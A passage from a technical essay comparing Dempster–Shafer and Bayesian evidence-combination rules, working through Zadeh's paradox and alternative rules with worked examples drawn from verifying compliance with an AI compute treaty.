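After rescaling, the tumour has a probability of 1. *Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* shows that the two rules are compatible when each mass is assigned to a single hypothesis and the prior is either uniform or vacuous. In Zadeh's example, they agree under any prior that gives the tumour a nonzero probability. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer one framework over the other, although critics usually use it only against Dempster–Shafer.

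The zeros cause the problem. Each doctor has ruled out the other's favoured diagnosis, and once a hypothesis has been multiplied by zero, no later evidence can bring it back. A small change in the doctors' numbers is enough to change the verdict. Suppose each doctor moves a small amount from the favoured diagnosis to the one that doctor had ruled out.

| Amount moved | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion |
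|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Few doctors could tell us whether they meant 0 or 0.001, but that difference takes the tumour from certain to improbable.

In the monitoring version, the most important zero is the one the attestation report assigns to compliance. If we merge the two kinds of violation, the report puts a mass of 1 on violation. But the engineers measured false alarms from attestation in 5% of periods at compliant sites, so an alarm can't rule out compliance. The mass function is therefore wrong even before it is combined with another.

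### When the surprising verdict is right

Some defenders of Dempster's rule accept the result. Daniel (2010), in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, argues that if both doctors are reliable and independent, the tumour is the correct conclusion. One has excluded concussion and the other meningitis, so only the tumour remains. Maskell (2008), in *A Bayesian approach to fusing uncertain, imprecise and conflicting information*, agrees that the answer is right for anyone who trusts the experts' probabilities.

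Elimination of this kind can be good reasoning when each layer's evidence really counts against one of the alternatives. Suppose we change the monitoring example so that power monitoring finds no unexplained electricity use, which fits a compliant party but also one that has moved chips elsewhere. Attestation finds that some certificates are missing, which fits either a hidden run or chips that have left the building. A careful verifier would put 0.99 of the power report's mass on {complies, diverted chips} and 0.99 of the attestation report's mass on {hidden run, diverted chips}, and leave 0.01 of each uncommitted. The two sets overlap only in {diverted chips}, which receives 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, and there is no conflict. Diverted chips are now the sensible verdict, even though neither report alone favoured them over the other explanation.

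The doctors' numbers describe a different situation, in which each doctor positively favours one disease and considers the tumour very unlikely. Their opinions are compatible only if both doctors' evidence points to the tumour, and their own figures make that a 1-in-10,000 event. Anyone who fully trusts both doctors has to accept that this event happened, when it is much more plausible that one of them made a mistake.

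Daniel also considers this possibility, as well as the possibility that the doctors are excellent but somebody recorded their opinions badly. Perhaps the doctor who favoured concussion would have left 0.10 uncommitted, while the other would have left 0.14 uncommitted and put 0.05 on "meningitis or a tumour". With these masses, Dempster's rule gives beliefs of 0.55 in concussion, 0.35 in meningitis and 0.013 in a tumour. The doctors still disagree strongly, but the result is unremarkable.

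An analyst could easily make this kind of mistake in monitoring. On the power meter's form, they may enter 0 for a hidden run when they should record only that the readings showed no recognisable sign of one.

### Haenni's reply: the sources may be wrong

Rolf Haenni, who co-wrote the catalogue of source models in the previous section, replied to Zadeh in a 2005 conference paper. He proposed two ways to repair the description of the problem, both of which keep Dempster's rule. Dezert and Smarandache (2006) describe and reject both proposals in *DSmT*.

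One proposal drops the assumption that the diseases exclude each other, since a patient can have more than one. Dezert and Smarandache reply that Zadeh stipulated exclusive hypotheses, and that we can always choose hypotheses that are exclusive, such as the remainders left when a number is divided by three. The monitoring example also supports their reply. A party can divert chips and use them for a hidden run, but it can't comply while doing either, so the largest contradiction (0.9801, between compliance and a hidden run) would remain.

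Haenni's other proposal, to discount each doctor by 20%, is more useful. In the 0.99 version, this leaves a mass of 0.792 on the favoured disease, 0.008 on the tumour and 0.2 on the full set of three. Dempster's rule then gives beliefs of 0.44 in meningitis, 0.44 in concussion and 0.009 in a tumour, with 0.11 uncommitted. The contradiction also lowers each doctor's reliability from 0.80 to 0.44, the share of the surviving mass that comes from combinations in which that doctor is reliable.

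Dezert and Smarandache ask where the 20% discount came from, and why it should not be 15% or 22%. The exact figure hardly matters in this example. As the discount rises from 15% to 22%, the belief in meningitis falls from 0.455 to 0.434, and the belief in a tumour stays at about 0.009. Any discount above roughly 1 in 10,000, applied equally to both sources, makes the belief in a tumour lower than the belief in meningitis.

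Their question matters more when the two discounts differ. If we discount the first doctor by 10% and the second by 30%, the beliefs become 0.72 in meningitis and 0.19 in concussion. Haenni's reply therefore removes the absurd verdict, but the choice between the two favoured diagnoses depends on which doctor we trust more. The three-layer case had the same problem, because its verdict changed with the relative reliability of attestation and inspection.

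They also object that a contradiction doesn't prove that either source is unreliable. One professor may call a student very good while another calls the same student very bad, and both can be right if one means mathematics and the other means English. But then they are answering different questions, and combining their answers as if they addressed the same one would be a mistake. Verifiers could make this mistake if, for instance, attestation covers only the declared chips while power monitoring covers the whole building.

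Another complaint, made in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, is that analysts often say the result must first be checked for high conflict, but have no theory for deciding beforehand when to trust it. Discounting sources only after they disagree would indeed be poor practice, because unreliable sources need the same discount when they happen to agree. A verifier can avoid this by fixing the reliabilities before the reports arrive and applying them in every case.

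### Maskell's error probability

Maskell makes the Bayesian version of the same repair, and his calculation puts a number on how much trust Zadeh's result requires. Each expert has a probability p of being in error, independently of the other. The opinion of a mistaken expert has no value, so Maskell replaces it with a probability of 1/3 for each disease. There are four possibilities, with these weights before rescaling:

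- neither expert errs: (1 − p)² × 0.0001
- only the first errs: p × (1 − p) × 1/3
- only the second errs: p × (1 − p) × 1/3
- both err: p² × 1/3

When both experts' numbers are accepted, as in Zadeh's example, the total weight left after combining them is 0.0001. The weight of a mistake by one particular expert is roughly p/3. The two are equal when p is about 0.0003.

| Error probability p | Exactly one expert erred | Shared diagnosis | Each of the other two |
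|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 40% | 60.4% | 19.8% |
| 0.0003 | 67% | 34.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.001 | 87% | 13.9% | 43.0% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 2.6% | 48.7% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 2.8% | 48.6% |

(Maskell swaps the disease names, so the diagnosis his experts share is concussion and not a tumour. The values he prints beside 0.01 fit an error probability of 0.1, probably because of a misprint, and the row for 0.01 here is a new calculation.)

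The shared diagnosis is the most probable only if each expert errs less than about 3 times in 10,000. That is a very high standard for a doctor, and the layers in the worked cases fall far short of it, since they raise false alarms in 5% of compliant periods. With an error probability of 0.05 for both layers in the monitoring example, the verifier would assign a probability of 2% to diverted chips and 49% each to compliance and a hidden run.

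These figures are based on equal priors for the three explanations. If the prior for violation is instead 0.10, split equally between its two forms, the posterior probabilities are 94.5% for compliance, 5.3% for a hidden run and 0.2% for diverted chips. One report favours compliance over a hidden run as strongly as the other favours the reverse, so the relative probability of the two depends only on the prior.

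Haenni's discount and Maskell's error probability work in almost the same way. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 for Haenni and 3 in 10,000 for Maskell, because Maskell's mistaken expert still divides a total probability of 1 among three diseases. Maskell notes that adjusting the experts' probabilities beforehand would have the same effect as his larger model. But his model also gives the probability that somebody was wrong, which an inspectorate could use to decide which instrument to recheck.

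### Smets's reply: the list may be incomplete

*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Philippe Smets's transferable belief model doesn't assume the list of hypotheses is complete. The analyst multiplies the masses as before but doesn't rescale them, so the contradictory part stays on the empty set, which contains none of the listed hypotheses. For the two doctors, this leaves 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. Smets reads the large number as a sign that the patient may have a fourth disease.

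This has some appeal for a verifier, since any list of treaty violations is probably incomplete. Cyber defence has the same difficulty. In *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, El-Mahassni considers sensors that recognise attacks from a library, and warns that a system may misidentify an attack if its list seems complete but isn't.

This reading is impossible, though, when the only hypotheses are "the party violates" and "the party complies". One of them must be true, so the conflict of 0.637 in the three-layer case can't mean that a hypothesis is missing. Even with a longer list, if the truth were outside it, both doctors would have been wrong to commit all their mass to the listed diseases, which leads back to Haenni's explanation.

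The mass on the empty set also grows when nothing is wrong. Suppose a compliant party generates 100 independent reports, five of which are false alarms, as the false-alarm rate predicts. If every report has a reliability of 0.7, the five alarms together put a mass of 1 − 0.3^5 = 0.998 on violation, and the 95 all-clear reports put almost 1 on compliance. The conflict is the product of these masses, about 0.998, even though the system is working as expected. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* describes this as a general weakness of the unnormalised rule. Combining more reports can never reduce the mass on the empty set, so this mass approaches 1 as reports accumulate and can no longer be used to tell a real problem from a large number of reports.

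Dezert and Smarandache give a small example in which the conflict under Smets's proposal reaches 1 after three sources, and a fourth source then has no effect, whatever its masses are. Smets's proposal keeps the conflict visible, but this conflict is the same number K that Dempster's rule calculates before rescaling. An inspectorate could publish K beside its verdict without adopting the rest of Smets's model.

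### Zadeh's own condition

Zadeh wanted a test of whether an analyst may combine two sources at all. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recast the theory in terms of databases, and *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu) used this database version to state a condition for combining sources.

Each source can be represented as a column in a table that has a row for each member of some population. Each entry is the set of possibilities that the source leaves open for that member. Two sources are combinable only if they could be columns in one table where the two entries in every row overlap. The two doctors don't meet this condition, because the first doctor's column includes "meningitis" and no entry in the second doctor's column allows meningitis.

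The condition is so strict that an alarm and a clear pass only if their reliabilities add up to no more than 1. If an alarm and a clear each have a reliability of 0.7, the alarm column contains {V} in 70% of its rows, and each of these rows must have {V, C} in the clear column. But only 30% of the clear column's entries are {V, C}, so no such table exists, and Zadeh and Ralescu would refuse to combine the reports.

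This tests whether both sources could accurately summarize the same population. It is less helpful for evidence about a single party, where a verifier often must reach a judgment from two fairly good instruments that disagree.

### A source that overrides another

An analyst who sees a high K at least knows to look more closely. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Tchamova and Dezert, 2012) gives a case in which one source cancels another at any level of conflict, even a very low one. In a monitoring system, the masses could be as follows.

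| Set | First layer | Second layer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| {complies} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| {complies, hidden run} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| {diverted chips} | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The combined column is identical to the first layer's, as if the second layer had reported nothing. The first layer's masses overlap only with the second layer's 0.1 on {complies, hidden run} and 0.1 on all three, which total 0.2. Each of the first layer's masses is therefore multiplied by 0.2, and dividing by 1 − K = 0.2 restores its original value.

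Here K is 0.8. If the second layer had put only 0.1 on diverted chips and left 0.8 uncommitted, K would be 0.1 and the combined column would stay the same. A verifier who investigates only when K is high would miss the second case, even though the belief in diverted chips falls to 0 there too.

Tchamova and Dezert reject one defence of the rule as fallacious. According to this defence, once the first layer has ruled out diverted chips, the second layer has nothing to contribute, because its remaining masses don't distinguish compliance from a hidden run. Tchamova and Dezert reply that the first layer had only partial knowledge, so its exclusion of a hypothesis shouldn't bind the second layer as an absolute truth.

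They are right about partial knowledge, but then the first layer's mass function is wrong, because zero plausibility does rule out a hypothesis absolutely. Bayes' rule behaves the same way. If the first report has zero likelihood under diverted chips, and the second report is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, the second report can't change the answer.

Discounting the first layer restores the second layer's influence. With a 5% discount, the belief in diverted chips rises from 0 to 0.17, and with a 20% discount it reaches 0.44, above the 0.40 for compliance. The size of the conflict also affects the result again. If the second layer puts only 0.1 on diverted chips, the belief in them after the 5% discount is less than 0.01.

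A new combination rule won't necessarily remove the zero either. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) presents one designed for this example. Its output no longer matches the first source's, but it still assigns zero to the disputed hypothesis.

The opposite extreme is total conflict, in which each source excludes everything the other allows. Then K = 1, and Dempster's rule divides zero by zero. Bayes' rule also fails here, because every hypothesis has a likelihood of zero. The verifier learns only that at least one of its descriptions was false, and nothing about the party.

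### When the inputs describe one distribution

Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, found a mismatch that involves no zeros of this kind. Suppose an inspectorate has a large archive of explained false alarms, each due to a software fault, a cabling fault or an operator's mistake. One clerk reports that software caused 1/4 of them, and cabling and operators together caused 3/4. Another clerk reports that equipment (software or cabling) caused 1/2 and operators the other 1/2.

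Both statements are facts about the same archive, so if equipment caused 1/2 and software 1/4, cabling must have caused the remaining 1/4. Dempster's rule multiplies the clerks' fractions instead of subtracting them. Pairing "software" with "operator" gives a conflict of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the rule rescales the rest.

| Cause | From the archive | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 1/4 | 1/7 |
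| Cabling fault | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Operator's mistake | 1/2 | 3/7 |

Brodzik and Enders show that for inputs of this form the two methods agree only if K is 0. They also construct an example in which one source leaves some mass uncommitted. Given the facts of that example, the probability of the middle hypothesis must lie between 0 and 1/4, but Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 2/7 and a plausibility of 3/7, an interval entirely above that range.

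The answer is wrong because the rule requires independent inputs, and these aren't independent. The clerks are reading different totals from one archive, so they are unlike two witnesses who might be wrong for separate reasons. No alarm in the archive was caused by both a software fault and an operator's mistake. A Bayesian who started from equal priors and wrongly treated the totals as independent likelihoods would also get 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7.

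The example does refute the common reading of belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability. They can bound a probability for a single source, but after sources are combined, a probability derived from the same inputs may lie outside them. Brodzik and Enders conclude that a probabilistic reading of Dempster–Shafer results isn't appropriate in general. Shafer, as noted earlier, also rejects that reading.

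### Asking a circuit to decide

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the dispute with an electrical circuit. They designed it with a 6-volt battery, three light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and two branches that can each power the LEDs, and asked which LED shines most strongly. With only the first branch on, the currents through the three LEDs were 32.5, 0 and 3.6 milliamperes, or about 0.9, 0 and 0.1 of the total. With only the second on, they were 0, 32.5 and 3.6 milliamperes. These shares match a version of Zadeh's example that uses 0.9 and 0.1.

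With both branches on, the currents were 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamperes, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dempster's rule would have given the third LED a share of 1. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule is inconsistent with how nature combines the two sources. The combined currents come from a circuit simulator, but that is no reason to doubt them, since each LED's current is close to the sum of its currents from the two branches.

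The experiment shows that adding two currents gives roughly the average of their shares. It can't show how to weigh evidence, because the branches cause the light rather than provide evidence about a fixed but unknown fact. Switching on the second branch changes which LED is brightest, whereas a second doctor's opinion doesn't change the patient's disease.

A different device, two coloured filters placed one behind the other, would support the opposite conclusion. The first filter passes 90% of red light, no green and 10% of blue, and the second passes no red, 90% of green and 10% of blue. When white light shines through both, only blue comes out, at 1% of its original strength, which matches Dempster's rule. The conclusion therefore depends on the device chosen, because the fractions passed by successive filters multiply, while parallel currents add.

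### What remains of the charge against the rule

Most of these anomalies come from the model, meaning the description of the sources that the analyst gives to the rule. The certain tumour and the overridden layer occur only when a source rules out a possibility with no allowance for error. Brodzik and Enders's mismatch occurs only when the inputs aren't independent evidence. The anomaly of the ten clears in the previous section also came from the model, and it arose without any conflict. Bayes' rule reproduces the certain tumour, the overridden layer and the 1/7 from the same inputs, so switching frameworks would not have corrected any of them.

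The rescaling step does have two weaknesses, which Bayes' rule shares because it also rescales. First, it multiplies the remaining masses by 1/(1 − K), which is about 2.8 in the three-layer case when every reliability is 0.7 and about 9 when every reliability is 0.9. For Zadeh's doctors the factor is 10,000, which is why moving a mass of 0.001 could overturn the verdict. Second, the final masses don't show how much the rule discarded. The overriding example produced the same output with K at 0.1 and at 0.8, so only an analyst who had recorded K could tell the two cases apart.

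Publishing K would help, but K doesn't directly measure how suspicious the party's behaviour is. In the three-layer case, K changes with the reliability the verifier assumes, even though the alarm and the two clears stay the same. With the alarm's strength set at 0.95, K is 0 when the verifier gives clears from untested layers no weight, 0.48 when it assumes a reliability during violations of 0.3, and 0.86 when it assumes 0.7. The reports contradict each other only to the extent that the verifier believes its layers would have detected a violation, and for an untested layer that belief is a guess.

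## Choosing a different rule for conflicting or dependent layers

Zadeh's example led many researchers to replace Dempster's rule. Most of the replacements still multiply the masses and differ only in where they assign the contradictory products that Dempster's rule discards. The choice of rule can therefore change the verdict a great deal when the conflict is large, as in the three-layer case with a reliability of 0.7 throughout. A few rules instead address layers that may draw on the same evidence.

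### Where the conflicting mass can go

Multiplying the three reports leaves 0.063 on {V}, 0.273 on {C}, 0.027 on {V, C} and 0.637 in conflict. Smets's unnormalised rule keeps the conflict on the empty set, so violation has a belief of 0.063 and a plausibility of only 0.090.

Ronald Yager assumes that a contradiction makes the result unreliable, so his rule moves the conflicting mass to the full set of hypotheses. The belief in violation is still 0.063, but its plausibility rises to 0.063 + 0.027 + 0.637 = 0.727. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume instead that one of two contradictory sources is right. Their rule moves each contradictory product to the union of the sets involved. With only two hypotheses, the union of {V} and {C} is the full set, so the result is the same as Yager's. The rules differ when there are three hypotheses. For Zadeh's two doctors, Daniel calculates that Yager's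 rule leaves 0.9999 uncommitted, while the Dubois–Prade rule puts 0.98 on the pair of diagnoses the doctors favoured.

The disjunctive rule assigns every product of masses to the union of the hypotheses involved, whether or not they contradict each other. Smarandache and Dezert explain in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence* that analysts usually prefer it when they know that one source is mistaken but not which one. A hypothesis keeps mass of its own only if every layer supports it. No hypothesis has that support in the three-layer case, so the result is vacuous. The rule is hardly more useful when the layers agree, because each further clear lowers the belief in compliance. One clear gives a belief of 0.7, two give 0.49, and the ten-layer case gives 0.7^10, or about 0.03.

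Catherine Murphy proposed averaging the mass functions. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (Zhou, Martin and Pan, 2018) defines her rule as the plain average, which gives a belief of 0.233 and a plausibility of 0.533 for violation. Murphy's full proposal then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, twice if there are three sources. This gives a belief of 0.217 and a plausibility of 0.264, close to the results of applying Dempster's rule directly.

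### Proportional redistribution

The proportional conflict redistribution rules, PCR5 and PCR6, return each contradictory product to the sets that produced it. *Information Fusion with Belief Functions*, by Ilin and Blasch, sets out both procedures step by step. PCR6 is simpler because it divides each product in proportion to the masses that went into it. The three-layer case has three such products.

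| Attestation | Power monitoring | Inspection | Product | To {V} | To {C} | To {V, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {V}, 0.7 | {C}, 0.7 | {C}, 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.114 | 0.229 | 0 |
| {V}, 0.7 | {C}, 0.7 | {V, C}, 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.026 |
| {V}, 0.7 | {V, C}, 0.3 | {C}, 0.7 | 0.147 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.026 |

Adding these shares to the masses that were never in conflict gives 0.298 on {V}, 0.623 on {C} and 0.079 on {V, C}. The belief in violation is therefore 0.298 and its plausibility is 0.377.

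PCR5 differs in that it gives no share to {V, C} and multiplies the masses of layers that support the same hypothesis before dividing the product. In the top row, the two clears count as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 against the alarm's 0.7, so the alarm gets the larger share although it is outnumbered. The belief in violation is 0.412.

Under PCR5, additional clear reports can raise the belief in a violation when they should lower it. One alarm against three clears gives a belief of 0.428, higher than against two, and one alarm against nine clears gives 0.60. PCR6 gives 0.08 for one alarm against nine clears. Ilin and Blasch found a similar pattern when they simulated up to five sensors identifying a target. PCR5 became much less accurate as sensors were added, and PCR6 was the most accurate rule. But they knew every simulated sensor's error rates and used them to set the masses.

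### How much the choice of rule matters

| Rule | Belief in violation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.174 | 0.248 |
| Smets, unnormalised | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Yager, or Dubois–Prade | 0.063 | 0.727 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.233 | 0.533 |
| Murphy, average combined with itself | 0.217 | 0.264 |
| PCR5 | 0.412 | 0.439 |
| PCR6 | 0.298 | 0.377 |

Switching to one of these rules changes the answer more than most new reports would. If a fourth layer of the same reliability also raised an alarm, then under Dempster's rule the plausibility of violation would rise from 0.248 to 0.524 and the belief from 0.174 to 0.476. Without any new report, switching to Yager's rule raises the plausibility to 0.727, and switching to PCR5 raises the belief to 0.412.

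The table could also be much longer. Smarandache and Dezert present a general formula, which Inagaki published first and which Lefèvre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe reached independently about ten years later:

m(A) = [sum of the products whose sets overlap in exactly A] + w(A) × K

The weights w(A) can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and each choice of weights gives a different combination rule. In the three-layer case, the belief in violation can be anywhere from 0.063 to 0.700, depending on the weights. Smarandache and Dezert's SDL rule, which sets the weights according to how much mass the sources together give each set, produces a belief of 0.212 and a plausibility of 0.430.

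### Order, indecision and hindsight

Dempster's rule is associative, so reports can be combined in batches, in any order, without changing the result. Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule are also associative, but Yager's rule, the Dubois–Prade rule, averaging and SDL are not. If a verifier using Yager's rule combines the two clear reports first and then adds the alarm, the plausibility of violation is 0.727 and the belief in compliance is 0.273. If it combines the alarm with one clear report first and then adds the other, the plausibility of violation falls to 0.384 and the belief in compliance rises to 0.616. A party that knew an alarm was coming would therefore want an inspection scheduled after it.

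Averaging also depends on the order of the reports. Averaging two at a time gives the latest report half the total weight, so the belief in violation is 0.35 if the alarm comes last and 0.175 if it comes earlier. A verifier can avoid this by storing all the reports and combining them at once, but the treaty would then have to define which reports to combine, and combining them weekly could lead to a different verdict than combining them monthly.

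Designers of new rules don't always notice when a rule isn't associative. *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2023) gives a simple counterexample showing that a rule presented as associative is not. Its inventors' results therefore depended on the arbitrary order in which they had combined the evidence.

Rules that move conflict to the full set of hypotheses also tend to give indecisive results. If one layer raises an alarm and nine report clear, all with a reliability of 0.7, Yager's rule leaves 0.70 of the belief mass uncommitted. The plausibility of violation is therefore 0.70, and it stays there however many more clears arrive. Lone alarms are common in a ten-layer system even when the party is honest, and each one would leave the verifier with little to act on.

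Another danger is that a verifier picks the rule after seeing the reports, to justify the decision it wants. In the three-layer case, it could use a published method to justify either closing the case or inspecting again. Dempster's rule would support closing the case because it gives compliance a belief of 0.75, and Yager's rule would support another inspection because it gives violation a plausibility of 0.73.

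El-Mahassni selects the rule through a fixed list of questions, which makes it harder to choose a convenient answer but doesn't ensure that the chosen rule is a good one. If the set of hypotheses may be incomplete, the analyst uses Smets's rule. If it is complete but at least one report is unreliable, the analyst uses a rule that El-Mahassni attributes to Dubois and Prade, although the formula is that of the disjunctive rule. If neither condition holds but parts of the evidence conflict, the analyst uses Yager's rule, and otherwise Dempster's. In the three-layer case, an alarm and two clears can't all be right, so the analyst uses the disjunctive rule, which gives no verdict here.

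### Correcting the model first

Haenni (2002) responded to Lefèvre and colleagues' article on the general formula with a comment whose title indicates his doubt, *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* His later reply to Zadeh kept Dempster's rule and changed the description of the doctors. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, summarises the objection that the trouble often comes from a wrong or incomplete model of the problem, and that Dempster's rule often gives reasonable results when applied properly.

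The three-layer case supports Haenni. K is 0 if the verifier replaces the guessed 0.7 with the masses that the false-alarm rate supports, which are 0.95 on {V} for the alarm and a vacuous mass function for each clear. Dempster's rule, Smets's, Yager's, Dubois–Prade, PCR5 and PCR6 differ only in how they treat conflict, so with no conflict they all give {V} a belief of 0.95 and a plausibility of 1.

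Averaging and the disjunctive rule still give different answers because they let vacuous reports change the result, which is a flaw here. Under plain averaging, the two vacuous clears reduce the belief in violation from 0.95 to 0.32, and nine would reduce it to 0.095, so a state could weaken any alarm by installing more meters with cut wires. Under the disjunctive rule, one such meter would make the whole result vacuous.

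The usual reply to Haenni is that nobody can correct a model without knowing the sources. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* argues that some problems are not repeatable, and that we can never assess an expert's quality on a problem that has not occurred before. The detection rates of untested layers present the same difficulty. This doesn't justify guessing the masses and then choosing a rule to repair the result, because a mass function can record that the detection rate is unknown.

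The choice of rule matters again once the verifier treats clear results as some evidence against a violation. If it keeps the alarm at 0.95 and assumes a reliability of 0.7 during violations, Dempster's rule gives violation a belief of 0.63 and a plausibility of 0.66, while Yager's gives 0.09 and 0.95. A better model removes this disagreement only to the extent that the verifier avoids assuming a value for the unknown rate.

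### The same alarm counted twice

All the calculations so far treat the layers as independent evidence. Suppose attestation raises an alarm and the inspectors' report also lists an alarm, but the inspectors copied it from the attestation log. If we assign each a reliability of 0.7, Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted masses, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the belief in violation from the alarms alone becomes 0.91. The belief should have stayed at 0.7, because the second report contained no new information.

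Two physically separate instruments can cause the same error. Daniel's example is a physician who takes two identical X-rays in one session because the first may be blurred. If both show the same thing, the physician has one argument repeated, whereas an X-ray and a laboratory test would provide two. Similarly, two sensors may take their readings independently and still measure the same characteristic. (Equal numbers alone don't prove dependence, as Daniel also points out, because unrelated evidence can happen to support a conclusion equally strongly.)

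Denœux designed the cautious rule for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap in some unknown way. When each report's mass function supports a single hypothesis, the report gets a weight w equal to its uncommitted mass, so a small w means strong support. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights of reports that support the same hypothesis, while the cautious rule keeps only the smallest. The copied alarm has w = 0.3 both times, so the smallest weight is 0.3 and the belief stays at 0.7. For more complicated mass functions, Denœux first breaks each one into single-hypothesis parts, then takes the smallest weight for each hypothesis and combines the results.

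Unlike averaging, the cautious rule is associative. It is also idempotent, so combining a report with itself changes nothing. This also keeps repeated clears from giving the verifier false reassurance. Ten clears, each with a reliability of 0.7, give violation a plausibility of about 6 in a million under Dempster's rule, but 0.3 under the cautious rule. The 0.3 is much easier to defend if all ten layers might miss the same method of cheating.

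The drawback of the cautious rule is that it ignores real corroboration. It would count alarms from two independent layers as one, and in the three-layer case it would do the same with the clears from power monitoring and inspection. If the verifier applies the cautious rule to all three reports and then rescales, the belief in violation rises from 0.174 to 0.412. The verifier has to decide which layers share evidence, which it can do from engineering drawings and reporting procedures without having observed a violation. It could then use the cautious rule within each related group and Dempster's rule between groups.

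In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo instead chooses the form of dependence that produces the least conflict. For one alarm and one clear, each with a reliability of 0.7, this lowers K from 0.49 to 0.40. According to Denœux, Cattaneo also proved that no rule in the family he studied can both minimise conflict and be associative, so the order of the reports would matter again.

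### Choosing assumptions without a track record

An analyst can choose what to assume about the sources and let those assumptions determine the rule. The reactor-safety analysis mentioned earlier, with ten organisations of unknown reliability, used such a procedure from Pichon, Destercke and Burger, in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*. They wanted a result that is both specific (it narrows down the answer) and consistent (at least one answer remains highly plausible). These aims conflict because stronger assumptions about the sources rule out more answers and so create more contradictions.

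Consistency is the plausibility of the most plausible hypothesis before any rescaling. The analyst starts by assuming that every source is reliable and relaxes that assumption only until consistency reaches a chosen threshold. Pichon and colleagues regard any threshold above 0.5 as reasonable and suggest 0.8.

In the nuclear test, the organisations estimated the second peak in the temperature of a reactor's fuel cladding. With the threshold at 0.8, the assumption that nine of the ten organisations were reliable would have narrowly passed. Pichon and colleagues highlighted the result of assuming that eight were reliable, which favoured two neighbouring temperature bands out of six. They liked that an engineer could understand the assumption without studying belief functions. The organisations' estimates could be checked against measurements from a physical experiment, but an AI treaty has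 no comparable measurement of a real violation.

In the three-layer case, the procedure amounts to the majority vote described earlier and gives violation a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.51. No reasonable threshold would change that, because consistency is 0.3 when all three layers are assumed reliable and 1 when at least two are.

Another version of the procedure lowers the reliabilities gradually, and faster for sources that experts trust less. The conclusion then depends on which layers the verifier discounts first. If the verifier leaves the alarm at 0.7 and lowers the reliability of the two clears until consistency reaches 0.8, the belief in violation is 0.56. If it lowers the alarm's reliability instead, the belief in compliance is 0.73. The known false-alarm rate is a reason to discount the clears first, but that reason comes from the engineers' measurements, not from the procedure.

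The procedure has a more serious limitation in the ten-layer case, because it drops its first assumption, that all ten layers are reliable, only when the layers disagree. Ten clears are consistent with each other, so it keeps that assumption and all but rules out a violation, even though ten layers that cannot detect anything would also all report clear during a violation.

### Weighting layers by agreement or past performance

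Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, proposes estimating reliability from disagreement when there are no past cases to learn from. The analyst measures how far each mass function lies from the others and discounts the outliers most. In the three-layer case, the alarm's average distance from the two clears is 0.7, while each clear's average distance from the other reports is 0.35. One of Martin's formulas, √(1 − distance²), converts these distances into factors of 0.71 for the alarm and 0.94 for each clear. The alarm gets the lower factor only because it is outnumbered. Multiplying the original reliabilities by these factors and applying Dempster's rule lowers the belief in violation from 0.174 to 0.106.

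Zhou and colleagues build the same idea into a rule for combining many sources, which assumes that at least half are reliable. That assumption may be sensible for a large group of people answering a question they all understand. But a state that cheats has a strong incentive to defeat as many monitoring layers as it can, so the layer that still works may well be the outlier.

Newer work tries to weight sources by their track record instead of their agreement with each other. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores sources on past decisions whose correct answers are known. Where the combined verdict was wrong, a source gains credit if it pointed towards the correct answer and loses credit if it pointed away. The method keeps separate scores for different kinds of situation and uses them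 to weight later reports. On 16 benchmark datasets, with decision trees as the sources, it had the best average rank against eight other Dempster–Shafer methods and three standard machine-learning methods. Removing the historical weights reduced accuracy more than removing any other component.

This scheme would do harm with untested layers, because their history contains only compliant periods. In those periods the combined verdict could be wrong only by accusing an honest party, so layers that alarmed would lose credit and layers that stayed silent would gain it. A power meter with a cut alarm wire would never lose credit, and the scheme would rank it among the most trustworthy layers.

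## Combining the reports with Bayes' rule when detection rates are unknown

Bayes' rule requires a detection rate. A verifier who doesn't know it can assume a value, average over the possible values, or calculate the answer for every value and report the range. With a prior of 0.10, these approaches give probabilities of violation from 0 to 71% in the three-layer case. The works cited below don't discuss treaty monitoring, so the figures for the two cases are new calculations.

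### Assuming a value

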